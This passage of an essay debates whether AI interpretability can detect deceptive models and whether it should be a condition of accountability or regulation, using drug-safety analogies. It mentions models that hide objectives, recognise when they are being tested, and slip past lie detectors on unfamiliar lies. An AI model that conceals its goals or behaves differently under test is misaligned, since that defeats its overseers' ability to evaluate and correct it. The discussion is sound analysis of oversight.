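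Hendrycks and Hiscott think these failures have a deeper cause. A large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and its behaviour depends on too many weak interactions to reduce to a short list of parts. Forecasters don't predict storms by tracking individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study broad patterns of activity across a network and learn to measure and adjust them, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

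In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted that interpretability would ever reliably show that a model was not deceptive, because a tool may miss deception that is there. He still wanted interpretability as one of several layers of defence. In December 2025 his team said it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards narrower methods that it could test on practical problems.

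The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the sceptics' view of the current tools. A method that helps least on the models that hide the most is far from being a reliable scan, and Anthropic has about a year left to meet its goal. But Amodei's argument about the limits of testing is stronger now, because newer models recognise tests more often. The two sides also disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since Hendrycks and Hiscott want to look inside models too, but at a coarser level. Medicine gives them some support, because doctors control lithium's main danger with a blood test, without needing a molecular theory.

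### A condition of accountability, or an aid to it

If nobody could be accountable for a model until someone could explain how it works internally, then by the same standard thalidomide's maker could not have been accountable until 2010, when researchers identified a protein through which the drug causes birth defects. Such a rule would also reward ignorance, because a developer that spent nothing on interpretability would have the best excuse.

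The condition is more plausible as a rule about permission than about who is responsible for harm. Under its plausible mechanism framework, the FDA expects a company to understand more when it can test on fewer patients. A regulator could similarly require evidence from a model's internals where behavioural tests can't settle the matter, for instance when the feared harm is catastrophic and the model can recognise when it is being tested for it. But the FDA also wants proof that a therapy hit its target, and a lie detector whose score drops from 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar lies doesn't provide comparable proof. If a regulator imposed such a rule today, developers would have to either hold back the models concerned or submit impressive scans that prove little. Holding them back might be right in some cases, but the regulator could justify that by the inadequacy of the behavioural tests alone.

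Interpretability can be useful long before it is good enough to be required. In response to the complaint that explanations of AI can mislead, Cinà and colleagues recommend training users and learning where each method fails. They compare the problem to the misuse of p-values, which is common among researchers but is not, they argue, a good reason to abandon significance tests.

Better tools would also raise the standard of care. No company could have tested whether a drug destroyed SALL4 in 1957, but one that sold a close relative of thalidomide today without that test would be careless. If researchers develop a cheap and dependable way to find hidden objectives, a court could hold a developer responsible for not using it. Some developers might prefer not to look, since anything they found could be used against them. A legal standard based on what a developer could reasonably have discovered,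 like the one California applies to drug warnings, removes most of the advantage of not looking.

Outside auditors would also need access, but the kind of access would depend on the question. When Goyal and colleagues measured whether a classifier treated two groups differently, seeing its internal layers made little difference, while querying it more often helped far more. A regulator could therefore require a developer to give access to its model's internals only for questions that outputs can't answer. The developer would then have fewer trade secrets to protect and less reason to refuse.
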